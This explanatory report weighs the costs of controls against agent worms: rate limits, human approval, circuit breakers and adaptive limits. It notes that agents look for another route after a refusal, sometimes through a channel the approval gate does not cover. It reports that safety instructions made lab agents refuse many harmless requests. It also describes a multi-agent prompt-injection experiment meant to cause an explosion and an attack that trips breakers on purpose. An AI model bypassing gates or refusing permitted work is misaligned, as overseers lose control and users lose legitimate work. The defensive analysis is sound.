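*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are built to look for another way to finish a task after a refusal. This can save legitimate work, but it can also produce more approval requests or lead the agent to send the message through a channel the gate doesn't cover.

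Requiring approval need not stop many tasks if agents make few requests. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), agents completed all 97 of the harmless tasks they were given from AgentDojo, a standard test of resistance to prompt injection, and made an average of 0.75 approval requests per task. At that rate, the example agent would make 30 requests if it did 40 such tasks a day, and reviewing them would take about 17 minutes at 33.2 seconds each. Simulated approvers answered the requests, so the test did not measure how long people take or the mistakes they make. When language models acted as approvers, they refused 16% of harmless requests written to resemble attacks, but this fell to about 2% after the researchers discounted the effect of placeholders in the test material.

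#### Waiting for the reviewer

A message can wait much longer than the 33 seconds it takes to review. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes an approval system for robots, notes that the supervisor's response time may be the largest part of the delay. If the example agent's owner checks requests once an hour, a message waits half an hour on average. A message the agent writes at 18:00 may wait 15 hours, until the owner starts work at 9:00 the next day.

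Approval therefore removes much of the benefit of agents that work unattended. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the product's original settings did not let users start a large task and walk away. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) than those who don't. If auto mode caused the whole difference, manual approval would reduce output by a fifth. But the heaviest users may have been the ones who chose auto mode, and the figure comes from the company that sells the product.

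#### The OpenClaw operator's report

Zhang and colleagues cite GitHub issue #58259, in which an OpenClaw operator reported that approvals took 20–30 minutes a day. They write that the operator then "downgraded", and they present this as evidence that people abandon security when it is inconvenient. "Downgraded" could mean that the operator loosened the control, or just that they went back to an older version of the software.

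The approvals were for shell commands, not messages. At 16.3 seconds each, 20–30 minutes a day is enough for about 74 to 110 requests, so approving every message from the example agent would take its owner about as much time. Software faults may have taken up some of the operator's time, since the report was one of 14 that Zhang and colleagues found describing failures in OpenClaw's approval system. In another of the 14, choosing "Always Allow" for a harmless command that displays the user's name also gave permanent permission to the program that runs all other commands.

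One operator's experience can't show how much time approvals typically take. But if the owners of all 40,000 active OpenClaw instances spent 25 minutes a day on them, the total would be about 16,700 hours a day, equal to a full working day for some 2,100 people.

Operators can measure both the delay from human approval and how well reviewers catch errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests testing reviewers with proposals that contain deliberate errors. The software blocks these proposals before they have any effect.

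### False trips across many agents

Suppose each agent's circuit breaker has a 0.1% chance of tripping falsely in each hour the agent runs. The owner of one agent that runs continuously would see a false halt about once every six weeks, while 40,000 such agents would have 40 false halts an hour, or 960 a day.

If an engineer needs 30 minutes to check and restart each agent, 20 engineers would have to be working at all times. If each agent is out of service for three hours, 120 agents would be out of service at any time. The labour averages 0.7 minutes per agent per day across all 40,000 agents, far less than approving every message would take.

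The more serious problem is that nearly all the halts would be false. If a worm had infected four agents and the breaker detected 90% of infected agents within an hour, the engineers would see about 44 halts, of which only three or four would be real. With 40 infected agents, nearly half the halts would be real. An engineer who has restarted hundreds of healthy agents may restart the first few infected ones out of habit, much as people get used to approving requests.

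The threshold for halting a whole network should depend on how many agents it has. In the earlier company of 60 agents, a third trip within 15 minutes stopped all messages between agents. At a false-trip rate of 0.1%, chance alone would cause that about once in 17 years. A network of 40,000 agents would average ten false trips every 15 minutes, so the same rule would stop all these messages within about five minutes of starting up. Independent false trips would rarely reach a threshold of 30, but a scheduled job that made hundreds of agents write to new recipients at once could still exceed it.

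#### Causing an outage through the breaker

An attacker can use a circuit breaker to stop legitimate work without a functioning worm. In the company of 60 agents, the attacker might email five agents and ask each to send a harmless notice to ten colleagues. If three of the five comply within 15 minutes, the circuit breaker stops all messages between agents.

Under the recovery schedule in the earlier example, the company would lose about 164 agent-hours between the halt at 10:16 and the first restarts at 13:00, and another 80 while the remaining agents were waiting to be restarted. The attacker would have spent a few minutes writing emails and could send new ones as soon as the agents were running again.

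Operators can reduce the damage by keeping each halt as narrow as possible. If all three trips trace back to one email, the software could block that email and any text copied from it, and let the other 57 agents continue. This would also be a sensible response to a real worm, at least until agents began to reword it. The breaker could also stop only messages to new recipients. Existing conversations would then continue, but a worm could still spread through them.

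A staged restart limits the damage from a repeated attack. If the attacker struck again after the first ten agents had restarted, only those ten would lose further work. But the staged restart accounts for 80 of the 244 lost agent-hours, and the company loses those 80 hours even when the alarm is false. Engineers who find no repeated text in the held messages could shorten the restart.

### The three costs for one agent

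| Control | Delay | Human minutes a day | Work stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit of one new recipient every five minutes | 27.5 minutes on average for 12 messages, none for the other 88 | None in normal operation | Tasks that time out |
| Approval of every message | Until the reviewer answers | 27 to 64 | Perhaps three messages a day |
| Circuit breaker with a 0.1% false-trip rate | None before a halt | 0.7 | Three hours every six weeks |

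Approval takes the most labour, and the labour increases with every message the agent sends. The delay and lost work caused by the breaker depend mainly on how long the agent runs and how unusual its work is. These figures are for settings that people could probably tolerate, but those settings would not stop a worm such as AgentWorm. A breaker strict enough to trip before an infected agent's second contact would halt the example agent every morning.

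### Security and cooperation in a simulated laboratory

A defence can also make agents less willing to help one another. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager, a literature specialist and a robot technician. The agents were trying to improve how well a material forms crystals. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent one of them a malicious instruction meant to make the robot cause an explosion. They never sent it first to the manager or the robot technician, so it had to pass from agent to agent.

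The researchers tested four defences. Passive instructions told every agent to watch for attempts to override its rules, and active instructions also told it to warn the others. The other two, which they call vaccines, gave each agent a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious message. In the passive version the agent remembered only refusing, and in the active version it also remembered alerting other agents.

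The researchers ran 36 simulations for each defence with each of five OpenAI models, and counted how often the laboratory avoided an explosion. To measure cooperation, they gave agents six unusual but harmless instructions and counted how often the agents followed them.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
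| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

With the safety instructions, agents refused many more harmless requests. The effect was largest for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Active instructions raised its share of runs without an explosion from 80.6% to 100%, but cut the share of harmless instructions it followed from 91.7% to 16.7%. The false memories improved security without measurably reducing cooperation, so the trade-off is not inevitable. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, both versions of the safety instructions made explosions more common.

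Peigné and colleagues tested defences that change how agents respond to messages. They did not test rate limits, approval gates or circuit breakers, so their percentages can't be used to estimate the delay or lost work those controls cause. The models are also old by now, and following odd instructions is only a rough measure of cooperation. But the researchers found the gap between the two kinds of defence only because they measured cooperation as well as security. Researchers testing message controls could miss similar differences if they measure only security.

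### Designs that cost less

Most designs that require less waiting or labour let routine messages through and either delay the rest or send them to a person for review. The table shows the labour the example agent requires at 33.2 seconds per review. The last row assumes that fixed rules allow 80 of the 100 messages and a second model allows another 18.

| Design | Reviews a day | Minutes a day | What a worm could still use |
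|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every message | 100 | 55 | Messages that the reviewer misjudges |
| A person approves only first contacts | 12 | 7 | Recipients the agent already writes to |
| Fixed rules, then a second model, then a person | 2 | 1 | Messages that the rules or the model allow |

Requiring human approval only for the first message to a new contact saves almost 90% of the labour and doesn't delay replies to known contacts. But it would do little against a worm such as AgentWorm, which spreads through ordinary replies.

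The design in the last row resembles one that OpenClaw is testing for shell commands, described in *Safer Than YOLO*. Commands that match an approved list run immediately. A second model reviews the others and may allow a low-risk command to run once. Anything uncertain goes to a person, and if nobody can answer, the software applies the operator's chosen fallback. OpenClaw calls the stricter setting, in which a person decides on every unlisted command, "noisy for busy agents". *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar sequence of checks but starts with rules that block dangerous actions outright. It warns that coarse rules block safe actions and that very detailed ones are hard to maintain.

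#### Approving in advance

Approving a message before it is due avoids the delay and keeps the review. In *ZeroGate* (2026), a person or service approves one exact action ahead of time, such as sending a finished report to a named recipient when it is due for release. The software then issues a single-use pass that expires soon afterwards and becomes invalid if the file or recipient changes. This suits the example agent, whose owner could approve all 12 requests the evening before. It would also stop a worm from adding itself to an approved message, because the text would no longer match. It doesn't help with replies, which nobody can approve before the agent has written them.

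Operators can also group several messages into one decision. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a system called IsolateGPT bundles related actions to reduce the number of approval requests while still showing each action. That would suit 12 near-identical requests, but a reviewer could easily miss an extra paragraph in one of them.

#### Notifying the user instead of asking

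*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for approval only when an action is irreversible or high-stakes, because users abandon an agent that interrupts them too often. It puts sending an email in a milder category, where the agent acts without asking, and the user is notified and can undo the action. This works poorly against worms because another agent may read the email within seconds, and recalling it afterwards would not remove the infection. Holding each message for a few minutes so that the user can cancel it would be safer, but it would delay every message.

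The same guide suggests that software could start to automatically allow a type of action that users always approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues against this, because repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. An owner who had clicked "Allow" on 500 harmless messages would then not be asked about the first infected one.

#### Limits that tighten after a warning

An adaptive limit stays loose in normal traffic and becomes strict when a breaker trips or the same text appears in several agents' messages. *HiveMind* (2026) adaptively limits how many calls agents make to AI companies' models at once. It raises the limit in small steps while responses are fast and halves it when they slow down, as Internet connections do to adjust to congestion.

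The same method could work for messages. Suppose an agent may normally write to 12 new recipients an hour. Each warning halves the limit, and every ten minutes without a warning raises it by 0.5. Three warnings in quick succession would cut the limit to 1.5 an hour, and it would then take three and a half hours to return to 12.

How much delay an adaptive limit saves depends on how rare the warnings are. In a burst of four messages to new recipients, the average wait is 7.5 minutes under a looser limit of one release every five minutes, and 90 minutes under a strict limit of one an hour. If the strict limit applies to only 2% of bursts, the overall average is about nine minutes. An attacker could still keep the strict limit in place by causing false warnings, but slower messages would do less damage than a complete halt. The main weakness of an adaptive limit is that it depends on its detector,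 because a worm spreads at the looser rate until something sets off a warning.

#### Tracking where the content came from

Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that records which data went into each file and compares the result with the user's rule. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test without human reviewers. When the software blocked every action that the monitor flagged or lacked evidence for, one agent carried out a harmful action in 5.0% of tests, down from 43.3%, with a small loss of harmless work. None of the tests involved a worm. A similar record could show which outgoing emails contain a paragraph from a stranger's message, so that people would need to review only those emails.

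### Who pays, and why operators switch controls off

As with the virus throttle, each control burdens the sender but mostly protects others. A rate limit delays the sender's work and anyone waiting for it. Approval takes the owner's time. A mistaken halt affects the agent's users and the engineers who restart it. An owner who spends half an hour a day on approvals gets little protection unless other owners do the same.

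Switching the control off is therefore often the easiest choice for an individual owner. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent acted without asking anyone. Some users had turned on "YOLO mode", which approves everything, to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. At 16.3 seconds each, 200 requests would take 54 minutes. In 31 reports, the approval request gave the user too little information to judge it, so answering would have taken time and added little protection.

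Sandboxes avoid many approval requests, and in the AgentWorm tests OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the worm completely. However, Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Owners who find approvals tiresome may not want to do that work either.

Owners cannot switch off a platform-wide rate limit, and it does not require anyone to approve messages every day. The delays and lost work then fall on agents with unusual but legitimate workloads, such as the one with 12 requests at 9:00, and the platform has to decide which of them deserve a higher limit.
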